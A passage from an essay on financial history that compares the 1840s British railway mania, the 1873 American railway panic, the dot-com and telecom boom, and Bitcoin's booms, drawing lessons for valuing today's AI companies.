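In October 1846 Dionysius Lardner, a well-known populariser of science, came close to spelling this out in a survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review*. He calculated that 9,000 miles of line would need £27 million a year to earn even a 5% profit, and that the yearly number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner did not add that investors were heading for ruin, and hardly anybody noticed the passage, which took up about 200 words of a 53-page article.

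This argument has two weaknesses. Revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, 60% above the supposed ceiling, because the economy kept growing and freight grew even faster. An investor who relied on the coach figures would have been far too pessimistic, though much closer to the truth than one who expected £30 million. Odlyzko also regards the argument as conclusive only from mid-1846, and share prices had peaked in August 1845. It therefore counts more against the people who kept paying for new lines, and against the prices that held steady through 1846, than against the peak itself.

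### Campbell and Turner: prices followed dividends, and investors had experience

Campbell asked whether railway shares were expensive compared with other shares. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the dividend yield (the dividend divided by the share price) of the established railways with that of the 22 largest companies in other industries, allowing for size and risk. A low yield means investors are paying a lot for each pound of dividend. On this simple comparison, railways were significantly overpriced in 80 weeks.

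Low yields are reasonable for fast-growing companies, however, so Campbell then allowed for the dividend growth that actually followed. The number of overpriced weeks fell to zero when he included the next two years of growth, but rose again to 41 when he included six. He concludes that investors showed "myopic rationality": they forecast dividends well for a year or two and badly after that, but priced railways consistently given what they expected.

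This does little to excuse the investors. In the earlier example of a share worth 100, the first two dividends account for only about 9% of the value, so a buyer who gets those right and the later ones wrong has misjudged the other 91%. Dividends were also a poor basis for share prices because companies could inflate them. Odlyzko describes companies that counted the revenue from newly opened stretches of track while paying no dividend yet on the shares that had financed them. This made the dividend on the older shares look better than it was, and shareholders sometimes openly agreed to it.

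Campbell and Turner looked at who the investors were, using the lists of subscribers that companies had to give Parliament. Merchants provided 31% of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers 34%. Women and clergymen provided 1.2% and the working classes about 0.1%, contrary to the popular picture of widows and clergymen gambling away their savings. The top 4% of subscribers supplied half the money. Of the subscribers who lived in Scotland, at least 31% already owned shares in Scottish banks. Insiders who sat on the promoting committees of new lines chose investments that performed no better than other people's, which counts against the swindle theory.

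But the 1846 list, which covers the height of the boom, includes only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, and so leaves out small investors. The lists also name only the original subscribers, who made the biggest gains, and not the people who bought from them. Campbell and Turner could follow buyers and sellers through the boom at the Great Western Railway, whose shareholder records survive. Losers outnumbered gainers, largely because many people bought for the first time between 1845 and 1848. Merchants were more likely to have sold at a gain, and women and inexperienced investors were more likely to have lost. So naive investors probably did not cause the boom, but they seem to have done worse than others in it.

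Much of this is compatible with Odlyzko's account. His complaint is that investors, among them Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, had the information and did not use it. He and Campbell mainly disagree about whether investors could reasonably have foreseen the fall in dividends. Campbell thinks the extent of new building, the failed harvests and the crisis of 1847 were all hard to predict. That is fair for the harvests but less convincing for the building, because Parliament published what it had authorised, and Lardner did the calculation. In the investors' defence, John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the day, had been predicting poor returns for railway shareholders since 1832 and had so far been wrong. In terms of the definition P = F + B, Odlyzko's investors badly misjudged F when they could have checked it. Neither account needs a B that rested on resale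 alone, although the trade in scrip surely involved some of that.

The boom is also a test of Pástor and Veronesi's theory that technology shares fall because the required return rises. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence for it. Volatility peaked in 1845 and 1848, but under the theory it should have peaked at the bottom of the market in 1850. The evidence on beta is less clear, since one of Campbell's two measures was highest at the end of 1850. But a rise in the required return cannot explain why dividends fell by more than half.

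### America and the panic of 1873

American railways relied on debt, and their boom ended differently. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026), Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of finance, recounts it as a warning about AI. Between 1865 and 1872 the American network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, and companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. When earnings fell short, a British railway could cut its dividend, but an American one had to pay its bondholders the same interest or go bankrupt.

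Many railway companies were struggling financially. They had built duplicate lines and expanded into thinly populated states where there was little to carry. By the autumn of 1872, only about 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for it. The war of 1870 between France and Prussia then unsettled the European markets on which American railways depended, and by the start of 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million. To keep the project going, he began lending the railway his bank's money. His depositors could withdraw their money at any time, but the railway would take many years to repay, if it ever did.

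On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Investors who had never owned a Northern Pacific bond began to doubt every other railway and sold. Within two years a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and the building of new lines had halted. Ahamed estimates that the panic set the network back by five years. Building revived, and two more booms ended in busts before the end of the century.

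Cooke's failure shows how a bank can turn disappointing railway profits into a general panic. The duplicated lines would have lost money however the companies had paid for them, but borrowing made the losses sudden and spread them to people who had taken no part in the project.

### What was left

British railways kept growing after the crash. Revenue doubled from £12.7 million in 1850 to £26.4 million in 1860, when more than 10,000 miles were open. According to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022), a third mania in that decade added about as many miles as the one in the 1840s. The enthusiasts had been right about the technology but decades too early. They had wanted revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850, and by 1905 the railways of Britain and Ireland were collecting £109 million.

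The network was also wasteful, with rival lines serving the same towns. A planner might not have done better, because hardly anyone in the 1840s understood how railway traffic would grow. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient system.

The investors who paid for the railways did poorly. Someone who held shares in the established railways from January 1843 to the end of 1850 gained about 7% in total, dividends included, while shares in other industries returned 57%. Someone who bought at the peak in August 1845 and held until the end of 1850 lost 44%. Railway dividends rose only modestly over the next two decades and barely returned to their level before the boom. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but, commercially, "great failures".

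Later buyers did better. Campbell cites research by the economic historians Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, who found that railway shares gave quite attractive returns between 1870 and the late 1890s. The companies were no more profitable than before, but their shares had become cheap.

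## What happened in the dot-com and telecom boom?

Two booms overlapped in America in the late 1990s. Investors bid up the shares of internet companies, most of them young, unprofitable and funded by selling shares, while telecom companies borrowed heavily to bury optical fibre. The telecom boom is less well remembered but has more in common with the railway boom, because it left behind networks with far too few paying customers.

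The Nasdaq, the exchange where most American technology companies list their shares, shows the size of the first boom:

| Date | Nasdaq Composite index | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1994 | 752 | |
| End of 1996 | 1,291 | +72% |
| End of 1998 | 2,193 | +70% |
| End of 1999 | 4,069 | +86% |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | +24% |
| End of 2000 | 2,471 | −51% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | −55% |

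Two-thirds of the rise came in the last fifteen months, and the fall from peak to trough was 78%. Internet shares swung even more sharply. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson followed 400 internet companies and found that their shares rose roughly tenfold on average between the start of 1998 and February 2000, then lost the whole gain by the end of 2000.

Price-earnings ratios are useless for companies without earnings, so Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, sorted Nasdaq companies by the ratio of share price to sales. Share prices in the most expensive fifth quadrupled in about two years. The boom and the crash barely affected the rest. Only about one in seven of the technology companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 was profitable, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks new listings.

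Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems, later explained that when Sun's shares sold for ten times sales, paying shareholders back in ten years would have meant giving them all of its revenue, with nothing spent on staff, other costs or taxes. Share prices of internet companies implied more extreme forecasts. As Brunnermeier and Nagel summarise Ofek and Richardson's estimate, those prices made sense if profits grew about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, and investors required no return in the meantime. The estimate also generously assumes that the companies were already as profitable, relative to sales, as established businesses.

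### Few shares for sale

Ofek and Richardson think a shortage of tradable shares helps to explain these prices. When an internet company listed, it typically sold 15% to 20% of its shares to the public. The founders, employees and early backers who owned the rest had to sign a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell, usually for six months.

In the earlier example of Edward Miller's theory, five investors valued a share at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and the price was 120 because there were only enough shares for two of them. If a lock-up ends and there are now enough shares for four, the price has to fall to 80 to find a fourth buyer, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

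Option prices give some evidence of how hard it was to bet against internet companies. A trader can combine options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a set price, to get the same payoff as owning the share. If the share costs more than this combination, short sellers should sell the share until the gap closes, so a gap that remains can be a sign that short selling is difficult. Ofek and Richardson found that in February 2000, after trading costs, the share was more expensive in 36% of the option pairs they checked for internet companies and 24% of those for other companies. The 24% figure is high enough to suggest that the measure reflects more than barriers to short selling.

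Shares fell about 9% relative to other internet shares over the four weeks around the end of a lock-up, when insiders became free to sell. For lock-ups that ended before the crash, a company's return relative to the sector was 26 percentage points lower in the following six months than in the previous six. The number of insiders selling each month rose from fewer than one per company to about four, and stayed there. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups on nearly $300 billion of internet shares had ended.

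Ofek and Richardson suggest that this extra supply of shares burst the bubble. That claim is harder to support. The lock-up expiry dates were public, so buyers could have anticipated the new shares months ahead. A later paper, *internet and demand curves*, examines the five weeks from 10 March 2000, when the average internet share fell 58% and the sector lost $698 billion in market value. Neither the number of lock-ups ending on a given day nor the amount of new stock on offer explained the falls. So the lock-ups seem to explain why particular shares lagged behind others much better than they explain why the whole sector fell when it did.

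### The professionals who stayed in

Brunnermeier and Nagel studied 53 hedge fund managers using the share holdings that large American investors must disclose each quarter. In March 2000 these managers' funds had 31% of their share portfolios in the expensive technology segment, which made up 21% of the market. They had nearly doubled their technology weighting in the third quarter of 1999, just before the segment's last and steepest rise. The filings leave out short positions, but the pattern of the funds' returns rules out large hidden bets against technology.

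They also timed their exit fairly well. Their ownership of a typical technology company peaked one quarter before its share price did, and had fallen by about 25% by the time the price peaked. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They showed no such skill elsewhere in the market. Twelve quarters is a short record and luck could explain some of this, but they seem more likely to have been riding a boom they distrusted than to have been fooled by it.

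The experiences of two fund managers show why it was hard to avoid technology shares during the boom. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares and sold nearly all of Tiger's technology holdings in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of one of its main funds in the last three months of that year, and in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that the fund would close. George Soros's firm had also been cautious, but it then raised its technology weighting from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter. The firm survived the crash, though it lost money and clients.

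These funds owned about 0.3% of American shares, so they could not have stopped the boom alone. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) studied a broader set of investors and found that institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. After the market turned, institutions sold and individuals bought faster. This fits poorly with the idea that small investors drove the boom while professionals stood aside. Ofek and Richardson find that institutions held a smaller share of the typical internet company than of other companies, but the two findings are compatible if professionals preferred larger technology companies.

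### Could uncertainty have justified the prices?

In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answer "not necessarily", because uncertainty about growth raises the value of a share. This argument is simpler than their model of technological revolutions, described earlier, which came three years later.

The effect can be very large for a fast-growing company. Suppose a company earns 1 a share this year, pays out nothing for twenty years, and is then worth 15 times its annual profit. Investors require a return of 10% a year.

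| Growth in profit over twenty years | Value of the share today |
|---|---|
| 15% a year for certain | 36 |
| 5% a year | 6 |
| 25% a year | 193 |
| Equally likely to be 5% or 25% | 100 |

Average growth is 15% in both the first and last rows, yet uncertainty raises the price from 36 to 100 times earnings. Nearly all of that price comes from the good outcome. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the share price falls by 94% even though there was never a bubble.

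Pástor and Veronesi applied this reasoning in reverse, calculating how much uncertainty about future profitability would justify the Nasdaq's valuation at its peak. They then used volatility to check whether that amount was believable. When investors are very unsure about growth, news changes their forecasts more, so prices should be more volatile. The uncertainty that would justify the Nasdaq's valuation also matched its unusually high volatility. They add that uncertainty matters most when investors demand little extra return for holding shares, since distant profits then count for more. Options data also fit this explanation. *The Behavior of Risk and Market Prices of Risk Over the Nasdaq Bubble Period* reports that volatility rose along with the index, although the two usually move in opposite directions.

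The check is weaker than it looks, because a bubble also makes prices volatile. Any one company might increase its profit 25% a year for twenty years, multiplying it by 87, but several hundred internet companies could not all have a good chance of doing so when many were competing for the same shoppers and advertisers. Britain's railway promoters made a similar mistake when they counted the same travellers for competing lines.

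The boom also produced a mispricing that can be identified without a forecast. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld organisers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. On the first day of trading Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. Each 3Com share came with a claim on about $145 of Palm, so the prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a working business with plenty of cash, was worth minus $63 a share. Uncertainty about Palm's growth cannot explain this gap, because 3Com's shareholders were due to receive the same Palm shares. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found that Palm shares were very hard to borrow and sell short.

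One odd pair of prices doesn't prove that the whole Nasdaq was mispriced. Pástor and Veronesi's argument is most persuasive for the index as a whole, which included large and profitable companies, and least persuasive for the few hundred internet shares. Statistical tests identify the late 1990s as a period of explosive growth in the index, according to *A Long‐Run Performance Perspective on the Technology Bubble*. But these tests use only the path of prices, so they cannot show which explanation of the growth is right.

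### Doubling every hundred days

The telecom boom rested on an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The estimate came from UUNET, one of the largest carriers of that traffic, and the US Department of Commerce cited it in a paper in April 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12-fold in a year and 2,000-fold in three.

Odlyzko, who later wrote the railway studies, was then a researcher at AT&T. In October 1998 he and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their finding that internet traffic was only about doubling each year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that anybody could have tested the popular claim that it was doubling every three months. The internet's American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, when the government still ran it and published the figures. Had traffic doubled every three months for the next six years, each of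 a generously estimated 500 million users would have been downloading 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that managed 28,000 bits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

The claim was true in 1995 and 1996. It seems to have survived after that partly because people confused network capacity with traffic. In a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced the Commerce Department's figure through another company's paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a transcript from May 2000, O'Dell describes the growth of UUNET's capacity, the amount of traffic it could carry, rather than the amount customers sent.

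Experienced engineers at the large carriers knew that internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed. When Odlyzko asked NANOG members about it in 2010, several said they had kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and one added that the exaggeration helped get budgets approved. Odlyzko had met the same attitude at AT&T at the end of 2000, when he persuaded managers that traffic on the whole internet was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share, yet many people in the room seemed disappointed. They had believed the higher figure, which made AT&T appear to be losing market share and so helped them argue for more money.

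Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, failed even though it correctly planned for traffic to double each year. In a later message to NANOG, Odlyzko explains that its mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Rivals did get them, many encouraged by the mistaken claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days. Global Crossing's expansion on land added to its problems. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt, and a buyer later acquired a majority stake for $250 million.

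### Equipment makers as lenders

Michael Powell, who headed the American telecom regulator, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had about $1 trillion of debt. Some of it was owed to the companies that sold network equipment. A young network company with no profits could not easily borrow from a bank, so its supplier would lend it the money to buy the equipment. This was an early form of the circular financing that now connects AI companies.

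Suppose a supplier lends a customer 120. The customer spends 100 on the supplier's equipment, which cost 60 to make, and 20 on installation and wages. The supplier reports sales of 100 and a profit of 40, and the growth in sales impresses its shareholders. But its own loan funded those sales, and it has paid out 80 more in cash than it has received. If the customer goes bankrupt and repays a tenth of the loan, the supplier loses 68 overall.

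By 2000 Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. One customer, WinStar, connected office buildings to the internet by radio and could borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent. Lucent refused to lend it more in the spring of 2001, and WinStar filed for bankruptcy in April, owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent's shares fell from $84 in December 1999 to less than a dollar by the autumn of 2002.

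The largest failure was WorldCom, the owner of UUNET. WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls and data over their lines, which is an ordinary running cost. As revenue weakened, its managers recorded billions of dollars of these fees as capital expenditure. A fee of $100 then reduced that year's profit by perhaps $10, and the rest was spread over later years. In June 2002 WorldCom admitted to misrecording $3.8 billion, and in July it filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false accounting. Like George Hudson's frauds in the 1840s, the fraud hid poor returns for a time but did not cause them.

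About 2.7% of the fibre was in use by 2002, according to a figure quoted on NANOG. That figure overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part, so it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, so the same traffic needed fewer strands. Odlyzko estimated that $150 billion was wasted in America and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), which takes the estimate from *The Economist*.

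Odlyzko's impression is that much of this fibre never carried any traffic, because better fibre came along. Carriers had commonly buried four empty pipes and run a cable through only one, and in at least some cases they later pushed the new fibre through the others. If that was typical, the lasting benefit came largely from the trenches and pipes, rather than from the fibre that people who defend bubbles often cite. His impression is an informed guess, and he was asking the list for hard data when he wrote this.

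### A mild recession

The American economy was in recession from March to November 2001. Output fell by less than 1%, a small drop after a stock-market crash of that size. Business investment fell in 2001 and 2002, but household spending held up. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, the government sent out tax rebates that summer, and rising house prices replaced some of the wealth households had lost in shares.

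It also helped that the telecom debts were spread among bondholders, suppliers and banks that could mostly afford the losses. No important bank had risked its depositors' money on a single project, as Jay Cooke's bank did in 1873.

The recession was mild, but it affected workers for years. Unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3%, and the number of jobs did not return to its early 2001 level until 2005. Low interest rates after the crash also encouraged the housing boom that ended in the much worse crisis of 2008. Economists disagree about how much low rates contributed, but some of the damage from the dot-com crash may have come later.

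### How long a survivor's shareholders waited

Amazon was one of the few internet companies that justified investors' optimism, but its shares still fell 94%, from a peak close of $106.69 in December 1999 to $5.97 in September 2001. It might not have survived if it hadn't sold €690 million of bonds in February 2000, a month before the market began to fall. It made its first full-year profit in 2003.

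Someone who bought Amazon shares at the peak got their money back in October 2009, nearly ten years later and before allowing for inflation. Amazon's yearly sales grew about fifteenfold over those years, from $1.6 billion to $24.5 billion. Investors paid more than twenty times yearly sales for the company at the peak, but only about twice yearly sales when the share price recovered.

That investor had also picked the right company. Suppose a more cautious person had put equal amounts into Amazon and nine other internet companies on the same day, and the other nine had become worthless, as the grocery service Webvan and many others did. Amazon's shares would have had to rise to ten times their 1999 peak for that person to break even, which took until October 2017.

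Buying shares in an established company was no safer if the price was too high. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directed internet traffic, was profitable throughout the boom and still is. At one point in 2000 its shares cost more than 200 times the previous year's earnings (Ren and Reinicke, 2026, *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*). They did not close above their March 2000 high until December 2025, although investors who kept their shares had recovered their money some years earlier once dividends are counted.

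## What do the crypto booms show about assets that pay no income?

Bitcoin pays its owners no income, whereas Cisco's shareholders collected dividends while they waited for the share price to recover. Bitcoin is a digital currency that a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008 and launched in January 2009. It consists of entries on a public ledger, the *blockchain*, which no bank or government runs. Computer owners known as *miners* compete to add each batch of transactions, and the winner receives new coins and the users' fees. The software limits the total to 21 million coins.

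Bindseil and Schaaf (2025) point out in *The distributional consequences of Bitcoin* that a coin yields no interest or dividends and, unlike a barrel of oil, cannot be used to make anything. Investors in railways and internet companies could disagree for years about future profits, so it was hard to tell how much of a price was a bubble. Bitcoin will never earn profits, so its buyers must either find it useful for payments or expect to sell it to someone else. This makes it the clearest case for theories of bubbles.

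### Three booms

Bitcoin first reached $1 in February 2011. In 2017 it rose from $900 to nearly $20,000, according to Chicago Booth's *What's the Fundamental Value of a Bitcoin?*, and two more booms have followed.

| Peak | Starting price | Price at the peak | Price afterwards | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $900 | $19,891 | $3,200 (December 2018) | 22-fold | 84% |
| November 2021 | $3,200 | $69,000 | $16,000 (November 2022) | 22-fold | 77% |
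| October 2025 | $16,000 | about $126,000 | $59,818 (2 December 2026) | 8-fold | 53% |

The latest fall may not be over. *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives prices of $78,034 a month earlier and $91,288 a year earlier. *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) reports that investors have pulled $6.2 billion out of Bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which hold the coins and which people can buy through an ordinary share account.

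Someone who bought at the 2017 peak and never sold had tripled their money by December 2026, a return of about 13% a year, while someone who bought at the 2021 peak was still down 13% after five years. People who expected the price to go to zero after each crash have so far been wrong. But the recoveries don't show that the earlier peaks were sensible, since the asset paid no income and its price recovered only because later buyers were willing to pay more.

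### Is the right price zero?

In *Bitcoin, Currencies, and Fragility* (2021), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues that Bitcoin is worth exactly nothing. He starts from the fact that its ledger survives only while miners maintain it. Gold can sit in a vault for a thousand years, but Bitcoin would disappear if people lost interest or a better technology replaced it. If the chance of this is 1% a year, Bitcoin has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Taleb uses the backward reasoning from the first section to conclude that a price certain to reach zero eventually must be zero today.

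That reasoning works only if people know when the end will come. Taleb accepts in a footnote that, without a known end date, a fast-growing bubble can keep a positive price, but adds that Bitcoin would have to keep growing forever. The roughly 20 million existing coins were worth about $1.2 trillion in December 2026. If their value grew 20% a year, as in the earlier example, it would exceed the world's yearly output in about 35 years. Taleb's argument therefore does not prove that the price should be zero today, but it makes it hard to believe that hopes of resale could support the price indefinitely. A lasting value has to come from something Bitcoin does for its owner.

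### The case for a lasting value

Dollar bills pay no income either, yet people accept them as payment. *Some simple Bitcoin economics* (Uhlig 2018), by Harald Uhlig and Linda Schilling, uses this comparison to argue that Bitcoin could hold its value as a means of payment. In their model of a future economy, every seller accepts both dollars and Bitcoin. If people expected Bitcoin to gain on the dollar, buyers would hoard Bitcoin and try to spend dollars, but sellers would have the same expectation and would refuse dollars and ask for Bitcoin. Both currencies can therefore circulate only if neither buyers nor sellers prefer holding one to the other.

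In the simplest version of the model in *Some simple bitcoin economics* (Schilling and Uhlig, 2019), the best forecast of tomorrow's Bitcoin price is today's price. This answers Taleb, because a coin that people use for payments does not have to rise in price by 20% a year, or at all. The price can still move a lot, but Schilling and Uhlig conclude that this volatility does not stop Bitcoin from working as a means of exchange.

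Taleb thinks Bitcoin's volatility keeps people from setting wages and prices in it. An employer who promises a salary fixed in Bitcoin needs customers who pay prices fixed in Bitcoin, and those customers need Bitcoin incomes of their own. None of them will agree to fixed Bitcoin amounts while the exchange rate swings by 60% to 100% a year. Uhlig's model avoids the problem by assuming that everybody already accepts both Bitcoin and ordinary currency, which Uhlig acknowledges may not match the present world.

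Scarcity protects a currency from dilution, but it does not make people use it. Anyone can also launch a rival, and Taleb counted about 10,000 cryptocurrencies in 2021. The theory does not determine what the price should be, either. John Kareken and Neil Wallace showed in 1981 that if two intrinsically worthless currencies both serve as money, their exchange rate could be almost anything. Uhlig's argument is as consistent with a price of $600 as with one of $60,000.

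Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Bitcoin Pricing*, tried to measure how much of Bitcoin's price comes from its usefulness. In their model, the convenience of paying with Bitcoin takes the place of a share's dividends. A resident of Venezuela, for instance, can use it when the national currency is collapsing. Unlike a company's dividends, this usefulness depends on the asset's own price, because a coin that buys more is more useful. Beliefs about the price can therefore sustain themselves, and the price can jump when beliefs change for no good reason.

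They built indices of Bitcoin's usefulness from events such as shops starting to accept it, trading platforms closing and hackers stealing coins. Changes in these fundamentals explained about 5% of the variation in Bitcoin's returns. This estimate depends on the indices and on a model that requires the convenience of using Bitcoin to be worth around 8% of a coin's value every week, which they admit may be implausible. Still, usefulness would have to matter many times more than they estimate to explain most of the variation.

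Surveys show little everyday use of cryptocurrency. In the Federal Reserve's household survey, 10% of American adults had used it in 2025, down from 12% in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *US crypto usage rises to 10% in 2025, Fed reports*. Only 2% had bought something or made a payment with it, and 1% had sent it to friends or family, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Report Shows Crypto Still Has an Everyday Use Problem*. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but Bindseil and Schaaf report that few people there use it.

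Illegal payments are a larger use. By one 2019 estimate, 44% of Bitcoin transactions were linked to crime. Bindseil and Schaaf leave these payments out because they do not benefit society. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a coin that a drug dealer will accept still has some value to its owner. Bitcoin's fundamental value is therefore probably above zero, though payments alone seem very unlikely to account for $1.2 trillion.

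### Who buys, and when

People mostly buy Bitcoin after its price has gone up, according to *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), which followed more than 200 crypto-trading apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. The average number of people using the apps each day rose from about 119,000 to 32.5 million at the peak of the boom in 2021. Increases in users came about two months after increases in the price, on average, and the price explained far more of the growth in users than economic uncertainty did. Bitcoin's reputation as "digital gold", a safe place to keep savings when banks and governments look unreliable, therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people buy it.

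Nearly 40% of the users were men under 35, the group that responded most strongly to price rises. Android users, who tend to have lower incomes than iPhone users, responded about twice as strongly.

New buyers also push the price up, so the researchers looked for price changes that new buyers had not caused. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining and the price fell 39%. The inflow of new users outside China then slowed by 30%. Riots in Kazakhstan, where many miners had moved, preceded a 19% price fall in January 2022, and the inflow elsewhere slowed by 15%. These tests are useful but imperfect, because a government crackdown is bad news in itself and could have put newcomers off even if the price had held.

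A separate statistical model estimated how the price and the number of users affect each other. A rise of 15 percentage points in the price increased the number of users by 3 points at once, and the number kept growing for seven months. A rise of 12 points in users increased the price by 6 points. Together, these estimates imply that a 15-point price rise immediately attracts enough users to raise the price by about another 1.5 points, with some further increase as others join. This feedback can amplify a boom that something else has started.

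The researchers did not have users' trading records, so they simulated the losses. About 73% of users had downloaded their app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, roughly its price in October 2022. If every user had bought $100 of Bitcoin in the month of the download and every month after that, 81% would have lost money. The median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

These widely quoted figures describe a moment close to the bottom of the market. If the median user in the simulation had stopped buying then and kept the coins, the remaining $469 would have grown to about $1,400 by December 2026. The simulation fairly describes the results of people who bought late and sold during the crash, but it cannot show how many people did so. It also assumes that everyone bought Bitcoin, when many people bought other coins, some of which became worthless and never recovered.

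One such coin was TerraUSD, which was designed to stay at one dollar. It collapsed in May 2022, and in November the trading platform FTX went bankrupt. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) found that in the days after each shock, holdings fell at addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoin and rose at those with less than one. They infer that large investors cashed out at the expense of small ones. The changes were only a percent or two, however, and a large address may not belong to a single large investor, because exchanges keep many customers' coins together at a few addresses. When FTX failed, frightened customers of other exchanges moved coins to their own addresses, which would produce the same pattern in the data even if nobody had sold anything.

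### Did somebody push up the price in 2017?

Tether is a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises that each coin is worth a dollar and backed by dollars held in reserve. Traders use it because many crypto exchanges struggle to get bank accounts. Its issuer and the exchange Bitfinex have the same parent company. If the issuer created Tether without receiving any dollars, it could use the new coins to buy Bitcoin at no cost to itself.

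Griffin and Shams (2019), in *Is Bitcoin Really Un-Tethered?*, traced Bitcoin and Tether through their public ledgers from March 2017 to March 2018. The 95 hours (1% of the total) that followed the largest flows of Tether out of Bitfinex and of Bitcoin back in accounted for 58.8% of Bitcoin's compounded return. Griffin and Shams chose these hours by the earlier flows, not by how much the price rose, and 10,000 random simulations failed to reproduce the result. A single large account made more than half of the exchanges of Tether for Bitcoin at Bitfinex. The buying followed price falls and clustered just below multiples of $500, as if somebody were trying to hold the price above a round number.

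The economists Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj disagree, reporting in VoxEU's *Stable coins don't inflate crypto markets* that new Tether had no significant effect on Bitcoin's price over the following 20 days, including during the boom of late 2017. They found that Tether's supply grew when its price rose above a dollar, as it should if demand for it is real. Supply grew because traders could then buy Tether from the issuer for a dollar and sell it for more.

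The two results can both be true. A buyer who steps in only after hours when the price fell could move the price at those times without changing the average effect of all new Tether noticeably, and Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj say that their totals cannot test the findings about individual accounts. Griffin and Shams acknowledge that a rich investor with real dollars and excellent timing could have made the same trades. Their main evidence that the dollars were missing is that Bitcoin tended to fall at the end of months when the issuer had created a lot of Tether, as though somebody were selling coins to show a full bank balance, but only a few months drive that result. The issuer disclosed in a legal filing that cash covered only 74% of its coins, according to Texas McCombs' *Tether Connection Puts Bitcoin at Risk*, but this was after the boom.

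Manipulation probably made the 2017 boom larger. It cannot fully explain Bitcoin's value, because the price passed its 2017 peak in December 2020 and later rose to six times that level.

### What carries over to AI

Crypto is a weak guide to what AI companies are worth, because these companies sell services and own buildings and equipment. If a share that pays a yearly dividend of 5 falls from 200 to 50, the same dividend goes from 2.5% of the price to 10%, so at some point the share becomes attractive to people who never intend to sell it. Bitcoin pays nothing at any price, so someone who buys after a crash still relies on other buyers. An AI company that never makes a profit offers little more protection than Bitcoin, but its investors can at least check its progress in its accounts.

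Bindseil and Schaaf argue that when early owners of Bitcoin sell and spend the money, everyone else has to consume less, because Bitcoin adds nothing to what the economy can produce. This argument is strongest when the economy is already at full capacity. A data centre does add to production, but a bubble in its owner's share price still transfers consumption to early shareholders who sell.

Crypto is more useful as evidence of how enthusiasm spreads. Promoters first presented Bitcoin as a way to pay, then increasingly as an investment when few people used it for payments. Investors had no accounts against which to check either story. AI companies publish their revenue, but much of the hope behind their shares concerns profits a decade away, which investors also have little way to check. Buying shares on a phone is now about as easy as buying Bitcoin, so newcomers may chase rising AI shares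 in the same way. They would probably affect the share prices of smaller companies most, since moving the price of a company worth trillions takes far more money.

The crypto crash of 2022 is a poor reason to expect the AI boom to end harmlessly, because crypto had financed very little outside its own sector. The crash wiped out more than $1.8 trillion, but Cornelli and colleagues found that it had little effect on share prices or wider financial conditions. They warn that the damage could have been much greater if crypto had been more closely tied to the rest of the economy.

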